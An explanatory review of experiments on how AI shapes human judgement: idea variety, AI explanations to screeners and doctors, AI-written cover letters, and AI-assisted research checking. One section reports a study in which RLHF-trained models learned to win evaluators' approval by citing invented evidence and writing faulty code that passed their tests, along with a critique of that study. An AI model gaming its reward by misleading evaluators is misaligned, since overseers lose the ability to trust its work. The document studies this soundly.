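The experts agreed only modestly with one another, so it is hard to be sure they were right wherever the models disagreed with them. But a company that used AI to both produce and judge ideas would probably conclude that the timing of the AI ideas did not matter. Innovation screeners illustrate a separate problem, which is how AI advice affects people who judge ideas.

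### Better ideas that are more alike

The screening premium is based on the assumption that every extra idea is a separate chance of finding a good one. If an AI supplies 20 variations on the same product, the team gets fewer than 20 such chances. Researchers have worried about this loss of variety since the early experiments with language models.

*Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024) reports an experiment in which some short-story writers could get ideas from a language model. Readers found these writers' stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writers were less creative to begin with. But the stories were also more similar to one another than those by people working alone. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer gains from using the AI while the stories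 as a group become less varied.

Later work found the same pattern in brainstorming. Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025) re-analysed an experiment in which people used ChatGPT for everyday problems such as choosing a gift, and found that their ideas were less varied. All three then worked with others on a larger study of product ideas, published in July 2026. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (Terwiesch, Meincke and colleagues, 2026) started with 200 ideas from MBA students in a 2021 innovation course, before AI tools were common. The ideas had to be for physical products for college students that could sell for $50 or less. GPT-4 then produced 100 ideas from the same instructions and another 100 when also given six successful examples.

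To measure variety, the researchers turned each description into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and calculated how similar pairs of embeddings were. A score near 0 means two ideas have little in common, and 1 means they match completely. The average was 0.22 for human ideas, 0.41 for GPT-4's first set and 0.43 for its second. Most of the gap remained after the researchers had an AI rephrase all the ideas, so writing style alone did not explain it. AI ideas were also more alike in every dataset they re-analysed from three earlier studies.

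College-age people then said how likely they would be to buy each product. Converted into probabilities, their answers averaged 40% for the students' ideas and 46% and 49% for the two AI sets. Of the top 40 ideas, 35 came from GPT-4 and 5 from the students. Both sources had supplied the same number of ideas, so an AI idea was seven times as likely to be in the top tenth. More persuasive wording does not seem to explain the AI ideas' advantage, because rewriting the students' ideas in the AI's style did not significantly change their ratings.

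The students had some ideas that the AI missed, but the further a student's idea was from the nearest AI idea, the less people wanted to buy the product on average. There was a loss of variety in this study, but the AI still produced most of the best ideas.

Similar AI ideas do not always lead to similar final products. In the experiment by Huang and colleagues, proposals from teams with early or late access to AI were no more similar to other teams' proposals than those from teams without AI. The teams with AI chose, combined and developed the ideas before submitting their proposals, which may have restored some variety.

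### When ten better ideas have a worse best idea

In product development, the best idea usually matters more than the average one, because a company can discard the rest. Terwiesch and colleagues point out that the quality of the best idea depends on the number of ideas, their average quality and how much their quality varies. An AI can raise the average and still make the best idea worse if its ideas tend to be good or bad together.

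Suppose a team needs one product and has ten human ideas, whose qualities are independent and follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The expected quality of the best idea is about 1.54. Now suppose an AI's ideas have a mean quality of 0.5 and the same standard deviation, but the qualities of any two ideas in a set of ten have a correlation of 0.6.

We can think of each AI idea's quality as the sum of a part that the whole set shares and a part of its own. If the shared part is bad, all ten ideas suffer, and choosing among them doesn't help. Choosing can exploit only the ideas' own parts, which have a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.6), or about 0.63. For a mean of μ and a correlation of ρ,

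expected best of ten = μ + 1.54 × √(1 − ρ).

| Ten ideas from | Mean quality | Correlation of quality | Expected best |
|---|---|---|---|
| People working independently | 0 | 0 | 1.54 |
| An AI | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.47 |
| A slightly better AI | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.57 |

The first AI's typical idea is half a standard deviation better than a human one, but its best idea is slightly worse than the best human idea. Raising the AI's mean to 0.57 would remove this disadvantage. So would a larger pool, since 13 ideas from the first AI have an expected best of about 1.56. An AI can easily produce three more ideas, so a small disadvantage like this need not matter in practice.

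The example also assumes that somebody can recognise the best idea. If the team chooses at random, the first AI's set is better by the full 0.5. If the team's judgements instead contain errors with twice the variance of the ideas' quality, the human idea it picks will be worth 0.89 on average and the AI idea 0.90. A team that is bad at screening therefore gains more from a higher average than from variety.

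The 0.6 in the example is an assumption, because the similarity scores of 0.41 and 0.43 for GPT-4's ideas can't be used as values of ρ. The scores measure how similar the ideas are in content, while ρ is the correlation between their quality. Two desk organisers with almost the same purpose may differ greatly in quality, and two unrelated products may both fail because students can't afford them.

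The limited evidence suggests that the correlation was weaker than this for GPT-4's product ideas. If the correlation were 0.6 and AI ideas varied as much overall as human ideas, the quality of ideas within one AI set would be only 63% as spread out as in a human set. Terwiesch and colleagues found about the same spread in all their sets, though rating errors could hide some of the difference.

Variety may matter even when a single pool contains an excellent idea, because if many companies rely on the same AI, each may get a strong idea that its competitors also have. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) draws on research on group problem-solving, in which groups that agreed too early lost their pool of independent solutions. Groups did better when their subgroups were only partly connected, which slowed agreement. The paper also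 notes that embeddings may miss kinds of variety that a human reader would notice.

### Using AI without losing variety

Some of the loss in variety comes from how people use the models. Terwiesch and colleagues found that some later models produced much more varied ideas than the original GPT-4, though o3-mini did worse and repeatedly suggested desk organisers. No single model given the basic instructions matched the students' variety. The variety of a mixture of ideas from four companies' models was statistically indistinguishable from that of the students' ideas, and asking one model to answer as 20 different people, such as a nursing student on night shifts, came close. Asking a model to make its ideas bolder backfired because many of them then involved scents. The newest model tested dates from February 2025, so the rankings may no longer hold.

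People can also supply the variety themselves, and it matters when they do. Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *What Is the Role for Humans in Creative Writing?*, passed stories through six stages: a plan, a draft, and two rounds of review and revision. Readers rated the stories 5.10 out of 7 for creativity when GPT-4 Turbo did every stage, and 4.35 when people did. But the AI stories scored only 0.19 for variety, compared with 0.53 for the human ones.

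Li and colleagues then gave people one role in an otherwise automated chain. People who wrote the plan made the stories more varied without making them less creative. People who revised also added variety but made the stories less creative, and those who wrote the draft or the reviews added much less variety. In the fully automated chains, the AI had mostly rephrased and elaborated on what it received. People more often dropped or transformed parts of the story, which may be why a human plan still shaped the story after five AI stages. The study had only about 24 chains of each kind, so the comparison between roles is less certain than the one between all-human and all-AI stories.

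An assistant can also prompt people to develop their own ideas instead of writing for them. In *Partnering with Generative AI*, Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026) asked 486 people to find new uses for car parts such as cameras and sensors. Some gave a short idea to GPT-4.1, which rewrote it. Others got analogies and questions from the model and developed the idea themselves.

| Help from the AI | Quality of ideas | Variety of ideas |
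|---|---|---|
| None | 2.68 | 0.343 |
| Rewrote the idea | 3.11 | 0.309 |
| Gave analogies and asked questions | 2.96 | 0.379 |

Ideas were significantly better when the AI rewrote them or asked questions than when people had no AI. Rewriting made the ideas more alike than they had been at the start, while questions made them more varied but took more mental effort. In a sample of 20 conversations in which the AI rewrote the idea, 90% of people accepted its version without developing it further.

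A second experiment, with 640 people inventing products for students, confirmed that questions led to more varied ideas than a single rewrite. Questions had no clear advantage in variety over an AI that rewrote the idea in several steps, with the person making choices along the way. Maier and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety results from how designers set up the interaction, not from an inherent limitation of the models.

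These findings complicate the advice to provide AI early. Huang and colleagues discuss an experiment by Qin and colleagues (2025) in which writers who consulted a language model before thinking of their own ideas converged on its suggestions, while those who consulted it afterwards did not. Both groups used the model before selecting anything, so the result does not support delaying access until after a team has chosen. A team could instead write down its own ideas, add the AI's and then choose. This might save some of the ideas that early-access teams never wrote down, but none of the five schedules used this order.

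## Innovation screeners who were shown the AI's reasons

*Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025) tested whether seeing an AI's reasons helps people spot bad advice when they decide which ideas to discard. The study was done with MIT Solve, which runs yearly funding competitions for social ventures. Screeners who saw written reasons for the AI's verdicts made no better decisions than those who saw only the verdicts. In the latest version of the study, the reasons also led screeners to reject more proposals that experts would have kept.

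### The same verdicts with and without reasons

The 228 screeners made 3,002 decisions about 48 real entries to a 2024 competition on health equity. According to *The Narrative AI Advantage?*, the study's first draft, 72 of the screeners were experts connected with MIT Solve and 156 came from a wider community. They judged whether each entry was good enough for the next round, using objective criteria about measurable facts and subjective criteria that required personal judgement.

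The experiment had three arms, in which screeners worked without AI, saw GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail the entry, or saw the recommendation with a written rationale. The researchers randomly assigned each screener to two of the arms. GPT-4's rationales were plausible arguments for its verdicts, but they did not necessarily show how it had reached them.

Screeners with AI help were 19 percentage points more likely to agree with the AI than unaided screeners, and the effect was strongest when the AI advised rejection. Okoone's *AI explanations can weaken independent judgment*, a business blog's summary of the latest version, reports agreement of about 75% in both AI groups and 54% among unaided screeners. If those figures are right, showing screeners the AI's reasons affected which advice they followed more than how often they followed it.

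The findings have changed between versions. In the 2024 draft, AI help made screeners 9 points more likely to fail a proposal. Giving reasons made them follow the AI 12 points more often on subjective criteria but made no significant difference on objective ones. In the 2025 version, which judged decisions against in-depth expert evaluations, both groups with AI help outperformed unaided screeners, but giving reasons brought no further improvement. In the latest abstract, for a November 2026 talk listed in TECHNIS's *Current Seminar*, the AI's verdicts improved decisions only when given without reasons.

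None of these versions shows that screeners did worse with explained advice than with no advice at all. But compared with the same advice unexplained, reasons made screeners especially willing to follow the AI's rejections, so they rejected substantially more proposals that the expert panel would have advanced. According to Okoone, reasons also reduced the opposite error, advancing proposals that the panel would have rejected. The panel's opinions are only a substitute for the truth, since even experts cannot be sure which early-stage ventures will succeed.

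Showing screeners the AI's reasons also reduced what the researchers call productive overrides, in which a screener correctly rejects the AI's advice. The first draft had suggested the opposite. Screeners who clicked more while considering a rejection on objective criteria were more likely to overrule it, particularly if they had seen reasons. For rejections on subjective criteria, Lane and colleagues (2024) found that more engaged screeners were more likely to agree with the AI. But people who already doubt the AI's decision may click more, and overruling the AI is useful only when it is wrong, so productive overrides are the better measure.

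Following a useful AI more closely did not improve the screeners' decisions. This could happen even if most of the AI's rejections are right, because the extra agreement comes entirely from cases where the screener would have disagreed, and the AI is more likely to be wrong in those. Suppose the AI's reasons persuade screeners to accept 20 rejections they would otherwise have overruled. If the AI is right about 14 of these, the screeners remove 14 weak proposals and lose 6 good ones, so accuracy improves. Accuracy stays the same only if the AI is wrong about 10 of them.

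Later reviewers can turn down a weak proposal that gets through the first round, but they may never see a good one that a screener has rejected. MIT Solve's *Did AI Get It Right?* describes a screening tool that estimates each entry's chance of advancing and sorts the entries into "Pass", "Fail" and "To Review". The third category lets staff concentrate on doubtful cases.

### Why a coherent story can pass for a right answer

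Screeners agreed with the AI more when its reasons were persuasive and consistent across the criteria. Lane and colleagues suggest that screeners took coherence as a sign of correctness. The abstract reposted in Ethical Psychology's *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (2025) links this to the mental load of rapid screening. Reading a fluent paragraph is easier than checking a proposal against every criterion. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, quotes the researchers' term "illusion of explanatory depth", meaning that people feel they understand a decision because they have read a convincing rationale. The experiment varied the AI's help across its three arms but not the time pressure, so it cannot show how much hurry contributed.

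Coherence is a poor guide if an AI can write equally coherent reasons for right and wrong answers. By Bayes' rule,

odds that the advice is right after reading the reasons = odds before × P(reasons, if right) / P(reasons, if wrong).

If the AI is equally likely to produce such reasons whether it is right or wrong, the fraction is 1 and reading them should not change anyone's mind. In *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) propose a model in which people instead multiply the odds by exp(λq), where q is the quality of the explanation and λ is how strongly quality sways them. An AI that is right 73.4% of the time has odds of about 2.8 to 1. Someone who doubles those odds because the explanation sounds good treats the AI as if it were right 85% of the time.

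Khanna and colleagues tested this with 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. For each of 15 cases from a bank of exam questions, students divided 100 percentage points among five possible medications, then saw advice from GPT-4o and could revise their answers. These 3,855 decisions were about treatment, though the paper calls them diagnostic. GPT-4o's advice was right 73.4% of the time, while the students had averaged 61.7% in an earlier test without AI. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice came with an explanation and whether it named one medication or gave probabilities for the top two.

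Explanations raised accuracy by 6.3 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when the AI was wrong. In the error formula, they reduced w and increased m. The AI was usually right, so accuracy rose by 3.3 points overall. Explanations also made students 4.6 points more confident when the AI was wrong. On the AI's wrong answers, explanations lowered accuracy by 6.6 points when the AI showed probabilities and by 3.1 points when it named only one medication.

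The students' results support the proposed mechanism but do not show that explanations are harmful on average. If the gain on right answers and the loss on wrong ones stayed the same size, explanations would lower overall accuracy only when the AI was wrong more than 56% of the time. Khanna and colleagues worry that better models will also write more persuasive explanations for their wrong answers. That could make each error more damaging, but better models would also make fewer errors. If an AI was right 90% of the time and the gain on right answers stayed the same, the loss on wrong ones would have to grow from 4.9 points to about 24 before explanations helped less than they did with GPT-4o.

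Explanations hurt some students more than the average suggests. When the AI was wrong, they lowered accuracy by 12.4 points among the more competent students who were suitably unsure of themselves. Less competent but overconfident students benefited most. An AI's explanations may therefore be most misleading to the people an organisation would most want to catch its errors.

### What only the human knows

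Reasons can also make people neglect information that the AI doesn't have. In *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025), 752 people recruited online played hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings for education, experience and personality fit. A formula that gave the most weight to personality fit determined who was a good hire.

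Participants studied ten past hiring decisions and then judged 20 candidates without the personality rating and 20 with it. The AI, Gemini 2.5 Pro, never had that rating, and the researchers told participants so. Participants decided on each candidate before seeing the AI's recommendation and again afterwards. Some saw only the recommendation, while others also watched a brief or extensive version of the AI's reasoning appear word by word.

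| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI without the personality rating | Agreement with it | Accuracy gained from the rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

People who saw the AI's reasoning gained significantly less from the personality rating, but this doesn't show that they ended up less accurate than people who saw no reasoning. Chen and colleagues say that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first 20 rounds, when people knew nothing that the AI didn't, so part of the smaller gain is due to their higher starting accuracy.

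The agreement figures are clearer evidence of misplaced trust. Seeing the AI's reasons increased screeners' agreement with it more in the second half, when they had better grounds for overruling it. This happened even when screeners recorded their own verdict before seeing the AI's, so that step is not a complete remedy. Brief reasons increased agreement almost as much as extensive ones.

### An explanation that raised only confidence

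Comparing people who see reasons with people who don't doesn't show what each person would have done without them. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) separated the effect of the AI's answer from that of its explanation by showing the answer first. They gave 27 people up to 16 puzzles that involved finding the missing panel in a visual pattern. Participants could change their answer at each step. The explanation was either a paragraph by Claude 3.7 Sonnet or, with a different model, a heatmap highlighting the parts of the image that had influenced that model's answer.

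| Stage | Correct | Confidence from 1 to 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Before any help | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After its explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

Seeing the AI's answer significantly raised participants' accuracy but not their confidence, while the explanation significantly raised their confidence but not their accuracy. Participants remained far below the 76% accuracy that the researchers had quoted for the AI, so the explanations did not help them recognise good advice either. With only 27 people, the study could easily have missed a small effect on accuracy.

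In a second experiment, 100 people worked on harder puzzles, chosen so that the AI was right on six out of ten. People who saw written explanations corrected 16.2% of the AI's errors, while those who saw its probabilities corrected 37.5%. This was the largest gap between any two forms of help, but the differences among the groups fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.055).

### Reasons that people can check

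The same researchers found that explanations helped considerably when they replaced the puzzles with questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Eighty people, in groups of 20, each answered ten questions with help from ChatGPT-5, which again got six right. Those who saw its written explanations were right 72.5% of the time, compared with 48.5% for those who saw only its answers.

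Explanations reduced both kinds of error. People accepted 89.2% of the AI's right answers with explanations and 62.5% without. They corrected 47.5% of its wrong answers with explanations, still less than half, and 27.5% without. The group shown explanations was the only one to do better than the AI alone, which was right 60% of the time.

An LSAT question contains all the information needed to answer it, so a reader can check each step of an explanation against the text. This changes the fraction in Bayes' rule because, even if right and wrong answers come with equally fluent reasons, the reasons for a wrong answer are more likely to contain a step that fails when checked. Stanford HAI's *AI Overreliance Is a Problem. Are Explanations a Solution?* describes research suggesting that people rely less on wrong advice when engaging with an explanation takes less effort or benefits them more.

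The experiments differed in how easily people could check the AI's reasons:

| Task | What people could check the reasons against | Effect of adding reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Screening proposals | The entry, for factual claims; little, for matters of judgement | More good proposals rejected |
| Choosing a medication | The patient's details and their own medical knowledge | 3.3 points more accurate overall, but 4.9 less when the AI was wrong |
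| Hiring with a private rating | Ten past decisions | More agreement and less gain from the private rating |
| Visual puzzles | The puzzle, after matching the explanation to the shapes | More confidence but no clear change in accuracy |
| LSAT questions | The text of the question | 24 points more accurate, with more AI errors corrected |

The first draft of the MIT Solve study shows a similar pattern within one task. The AI's reasons swayed screeners on subjective criteria, which the facts could not settle, but had no significant extra effect on objective ones. If explanations help in some tasks and mislead in others, that could also be why they made no significant difference on average in the meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues.

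But ease of checking can't be the whole explanation. The visual puzzles also contained everything needed to solve them, though comparing a paragraph with a pattern of shapes is harder than comparing it with a text. The LSAT explanations came from a newer model and may have been better. Another LSAT group saw explanations written by human experts, which people could also check against the text, but was right only 55.5% of the time. To isolate the effect, an experiment would have to keep the task and the AI the same and vary only how hard the reasons are to check.

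Explanations can also show people what the AI's verdict is based on. In *Preference for Explainable AI* (Chan, 2026), participants acted as lenders and used an AI's predictions of who would default. They were more likely to overrule its most profitable recommendation when an explanation revealed that it penalised women or non-white borrowers. In a secondary experiment, people undervalued explanations even when these complemented their private information and made their decisions more accurate. In the hiring game, by contrast, participants already knew which rating the AI lacked, so they learned nothing new about that gap from its reasoning.

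Khanna and colleagues estimate that showing medical explanations only when the AI is highly confident would achieve 70% of the ideal benefit, compared with 52% for always showing them. They calculated this from their data and have not tested the policy on new students. Okoone reports that the MIT Solve researchers propose giving screeners reasons both for and against each proposal. A system could also show the relevant evidence without a verdict, leaving the screener to make the first judgement.

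## Employers reading applications written with AI

The MIT Solve screeners had AI advice about applications, but applicants also use AI to write them. A good cover letter helps an employer partly because it is hard to write, especially for someone who doesn't know the job. If AI makes good letters easy for everyone to write, the letters get better but employers learn less from them.

Experiments show fairly clearly that AI makes applications more polished and more alike. The evidence that employers then choose worse candidates is weaker. AI can also improve hiring if it gives employers new information about applicants, as it seems to have done in an experiment with AI-run interviews.

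### When every letter is good

Suppose half of all applicants are strong and that, without AI, 80% of strong applicants and 30% of weak ones write a good letter. Out of 100 applicants, 40 strong and 15 weak ones send good letters, so the chance that a good letter comes from a strong applicant is 40/55, or about 73%.

| | Strong applicants with a good letter | Weak applicants with a good letter | Chance that a good letter comes from a strong applicant |
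|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80% | 30% | 73% |
| AI makes every letter good | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| AI helps only strong applicants | 100% | 30% | 77% |

When every letter is good, choosing by letter is no better than choosing at random. An employer who hasn't noticed the change will also be overconfident, because they will still think a good letter means a 73% chance of a strong applicant. AI can also make letters more informative if it mainly helps strong applicants, as the last row shows.

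### Pitches by experts and non-experts

Cowgill, Hernandez-Lagos and colleagues tested both possibilities in 2023 (*Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, 2026). They recruited 343 people to write pitches and 801 to judge them. In the hiring half, people with experience in either data science or management consulting wrote cover letters for both fields. In the other half, entrepreneurs with experience in either retail or education pitched a start-up in each. So everyone wrote both as an expert and as a non-expert. They first wrote each pitch without AI and could then use ChatGPT to improve it.

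Employers and investors with experience in the field each read eight pitches and knew which ones involved ChatGPT. For each pitch, they estimated the chance that the writer had experience in the field, choosing one of five ranges.

| Evaluator's estimate | Without ChatGPT | With ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Right and nearly certain | 22.2% | 18.9% |
| Leaning the right way | 21.4% | 22.5% |
| Undecided | 20.3% | 21.9% |
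| Leaning the wrong way | 18.9% | 21.0% |
| Wrong and nearly certain | 17.2% | 15.8% |

ChatGPT raised the average rating of a pitch only slightly, from 2.83 to 2.91 out of 5, but it made the pitches much more alike. It more than halved the variance in a score of how advanced the language was. Evaluators put the share of experts at 45% on average, with or without ChatGPT. But when ChatGPT was used, they were less certain who the experts were, and said they would pay 6% to 9% more for further evidence, such as a background check.

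Cowgill and colleagues report that ChatGPT lowered accuracy by 4% to 9%. The 4% is the increase in evaluators' uncertainty. The 9% comes from the logarithm of their squared error, which is very sensitive to the loss of estimates that were almost exactly right. The average squared error hardly changed, at 0.304 without ChatGPT and 0.307 with it. Always answering 50% would have produced a smaller error, 0.25, so evaluators were poor judges even of the unaided pitches and had little accuracy to lose. The ChatGPT version was always a second draft, so some of its polish may have come from the extra work.

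### Whether AI helps experts more

In the model behind the experiment, the quality of a pitch is the sum of the writer's effort, their expertise, the boost they get from AI, and noise. An evaluator who knows how these usually vary makes an average squared error of

(1 − ρ²) × variance of expertise,

where ρ is the correlation between the quality of the pitch and the writer's expertise. If AI gave everyone the same boost, ρ would not change, because evaluators could simply subtract it. AI causes trouble when the boost varies from person to person in ways that evaluators can't see.

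To illustrate this, the paper sets the variances of expertise and noise to 1 and that of the boost to 2. The error is then 0.50 without AI. With AI it is

1 − (1 + c)²/(4 + 2c),

where c is the covariance between expertise and boost, which is positive if experts tend to gain more. If the boost is unrelated to expertise, the error rises to 0.75. It falls below 0.50 only when c is above about 0.62, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.44. Helping experts slightly more than non-experts is therefore not enough, because the difference has to outweigh the extra noise that AI adds. In theory, AI could also help by favouring non-experts so heavily that a poor pitch became the mark of an expert, but Cowgill and colleagues think this unlikely.

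The researchers expected the writer's English to affect whether ChatGPT helped experts or non-experts more. A fluent speaker can keep questioning ChatGPT until a pitch in an unfamiliar field sounds right, while someone less fluent may manage this only in their own field, where they know the vocabulary. The results broadly agree. Among writers from English-speaking countries, ChatGPT helped non-experts more, and the logarithm of evaluators' squared error rose by 0.17. Among writers from other countries, it helped experts more, and the same measure fell by about as much. Evaluators' uncertainty did not clearly differ between the two groups, so the evidence for a reversal comes only from the error measure.

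### Better letters but no more interviews

*Labor Market Signals* (Abbas Nejad, Musillo and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with real recruiters and graduate jobs. In spring 2024, 137 students at two Dutch universities each had an hour to write a cover letter to Philips, PwC, Rabobank or VodafoneZiggo. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group ChatGPT 3.5 and a short lesson in using it. Two recruiters from the relevant company then graded each letter and CV without knowing about the experiment.

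Access to ChatGPT raised the letters' grades by 0.22 standard deviations (standard error 0.12), with the largest gains among the weakest letters. Applicants were not noticeably more likely to get an interview, though a study of this size could have missed a moderate effect. The letters improved most clearly in their opening and closing paragraphs, but interview decisions depended more on the applicant's motivation and the clarity of the writing, neither of which clearly improved. Letters written with ChatGPT had almost 40% fewer language errors but used longer words, which made them harder to read.

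Weaker applicants could have displaced stronger ones even though the average chance of an interview did not change. Abbas Nejad and colleagues put the grades into a model of a labour market in which the best firms try to hire the best workers, but they did not follow anyone into a job. In the model, the loss from mismatches peaks at 0.8% of the total value of all matches, when about 80% of applicants use AI.

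In this model, the loss disappears if everyone uses AI. AI improves weak letters more than strong ones but leaves them in the same order, so a firm that knows everyone used it can work out each letter's original quality. The firm does worse when only some applicants use AI, because a decent letter might come from a good writer working alone or from a weaker one with help. However, the model assumes that firms can measure the remaining differences exactly. A real recruiter judges letters with some error and may not see those differences once AI has made them small. If AI makes every letter equally good, as in the worked example, the firm can't recover the original quality from the letters at all.

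Recruiters can't easily solve the problem by spotting the AI letters. In a second experiment, 401 recruiters each read five letters from a set of 12. Those who had to guess which letters involved ChatGPT were right 49% of the time. Recruiters who were told which ones did not mark them down, but they rated the best unaided letters higher than the guessing recruiters did. Disclosure might therefore restore some of the reward for writing well, though only two of the letters were both unaided and from the top third.

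### What employers do when letters stop helping

In April 2023 the freelancing site Freelancer.com gave workers on its higher-priced plans a button that wrote a cover letter tailored to the job. In *Signaling in the Age of AI*, Cui, Dias and Ye (2025) studied 5.8 million applications from the months before and after the launch. Once the tool was available, workers used it for about one letter in six, and using it made letters much more closely tailored.

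The link between a well-tailored letter and a reply from the employer then weakened by 52%. It weakened even for letters written without the tool, presumably because employers couldn't tell the two apart. Experienced employers adjusted more. Employers also paid more attention to workers' records on the site, and the link between a worker's reputation score and getting a reply strengthened by 22%. Cui and colleagues found no change in overall hiring, completed jobs or wages.

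The employers may have avoided much of the harm by switching to evidence that AI could not polish. The switch protects employers better than it protects talented newcomers with no record, whose letters used to be their best way to stand out. Galdin and Silbert (2025) used data from the same site to simulate a market in which writing no longer reveals anything about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures estimate the effect of losing the signal completely, whereas Cui and colleagues measured what happened after a partial loss.

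### Training an AI to win approval

An AI can learn to polish its answers in the same way if its training rewards answers that look right. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people judge a model's answers, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their judgements. The first model is then trained to score well with the reward model. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested whether RLHF would make small models of the time more convincing without making them more correct.

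The study used two tasks, answering questions about long stories and solving programming problems. For the stories, it used one reward model built for the task and another trained on general preferences. For the programs, the reward depended only on passing the two easiest tests, to imitate how people usually check code. Human evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer about a story of several thousand words, or ten minutes to judge a program.

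| Training | Rise in human approval | Evaluators' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers that evaluators approved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. In the error formula, e stayed about the same while m rose by 18 to 24 points. Some answers about stories cited invented evidence, and some faulty programs passed every test the evaluators wrote.

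Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the original study's code. During training, the model saw only the start of each story, which was too little to determine the answer in about 87% of cases. The reward model never saw the story at all. The model therefore had nearly no way to learn to answer correctly and no reliable reward for doing so, and it could improve its score only by sounding right.

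Chandna and colleagues repeated the training with the general reward model, a newer language model and the full stories. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas it had stayed near 50% in the original set-up. When they kept the newer model but cut the stories again, accuracy hardly improved. They did not repeat the human evaluations or retrain the models in the other two settings, and they still accept that optimising for human approval can reward misleading people. But their results suggest that the danger depends heavily on what the judge can see. A reward model without the story is like an employer who has only the cover letter. When the reward model could compare the answer with the story, training on approval also made the answers more accurate.

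### Interviews that gave recruiters new evidence

AI can also help an employer learn more about applicants. In *Better Together* (2025), Aka, Palikot and colleagues describe an experiment with about 37,000 applicants for a junior software job. They randomly assigned 30% to ordinary résumé screening and invited the rest to an interview with an AI. The AI asked about the skills the job required, followed up on the answers and set a short coding task. Recruiters chose 35 finalists from each group, and human interviewers made the final decision without knowing which group a finalist had come from.

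Of the finalists from the AI pipeline, 54% (19 people) passed, compared with 34% (12 people) of those from résumé screening. The 20-point difference has a standard error of 12 points, so it could be due to chance. The AI interview may also have selected for motivation, because about three-quarters of the people invited never completed it.

A second experiment in the 2026 version of the paper addresses the motivation problem. All 1,108 candidates had completed the AI interview, and the researchers varied only whether recruiters saw the resulting report. Of the candidates chosen with the report, 46% passed the human interview, compared with 29% of those chosen without it (difference 17.5 points, standard error 8.5). Recruiters who saw the report picked people with weaker résumés but better interview ratings.

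The report helped because it contained evidence that the résumé did not. In the larger experiment, about 21% of the people who completed the AI interview had listed at least one required skill but showed no proficiency in it. A human expert who reviewed 60 of the recordings agreed with 96% of the AI's judgements about whether a candidate had shown a skill. In the platform's past data, the interview ratings improved predictions most for junior candidates, whose résumés were the least informative.

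Both experiments measured how applicants did in a human interview, so some of the gain may reflect skill at being interviewed. Aka and colleagues have no data on how well anyone did the job, and two of them work for micro1, the company that makes the AI interviewer. Getting the better evidence also took far more of applicants' time than it saved recruiters. Aka and colleagues estimate that applicants spent about 45 hours in AI interviews for every hour that recruiters saved.

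Interviews could lose their value, as letters did, if applicants let an AI supply the answers, so they remain useful only while checks for cheating work. The platform scores each interview for signs of cheating, and in the larger experiment recruiters rejected candidates they saw using other devices or browser tabs.

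## Reviewers checking research and AI answers with an AI assistant

Reviewers check whether a piece of work is right. In a large experiment on published research, teams with ChatGPT found fewer than half as many major errors as teams without AI, even though an AI assistant can read a paper, a program or a long answer much faster than a person can.

### Research teams that found fewer major errors with ChatGPT

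In *AI-Assisted Teams Outperform AI-Led Teams but Not Human-Only Teams*, Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 288 researchers to 103 teams. Each team had seven hours to check a published study in economics, political science or psychology, using the original data and code. The teams had to reproduce a few of the study's results, look for coding errors, and propose two robustness checks, extra analyses that test whether a finding holds up.

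One group of teams worked without AI, and another could use ChatGPT however they liked. The AI-led teams were not supposed to read the paper, data or code themselves and had to pass everything through ChatGPT. An error counted as major if it could affect the claims under test, for example by distorting a key variable. The standard errors in brackets are calculated from the paper's standard deviations.

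| | No AI | AI-assisted | AI-led |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 33 | 35 | 35 |
| Teams that reproduced the results | 94% | 91% | 37% |
| Major errors found per team | 1.70 (0.45) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.23 (0.09) |
| Minor errors found per team | 1.00 (0.29) | 1.40 (0.42) | 0.69 (0.27) |

After adjusting for differences such as the event, the software and the team's seniority, Brodeur and colleagues estimate that teams using ChatGPT found 1.02 fewer major errors than teams without AI (95% interval 0.30 to 1.74). The difference in minor errors could easily be due to chance. Teams that reproduced the results took 93 minutes on average with ChatGPT and 82 without AI.

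People with AI found fewer major errors than people alone, and the evidence for this is fairly good but not overwhelming. The adjusted result (p = 0.006) would only just remain significant after a strict correction for the seven main outcomes, and the unadjusted one (p = 0.049) would not. Teams missed an average of about 85% of the errors the organisers knew of in advance. AI-assisted teams missed 4 percentage points more of these than teams without AI, but the confidence interval runs from 5 points fewer to 14 points more. Much of the gap in major errors may come from the unaided teams using the statistics program Stata, who found more major errors than any other group.

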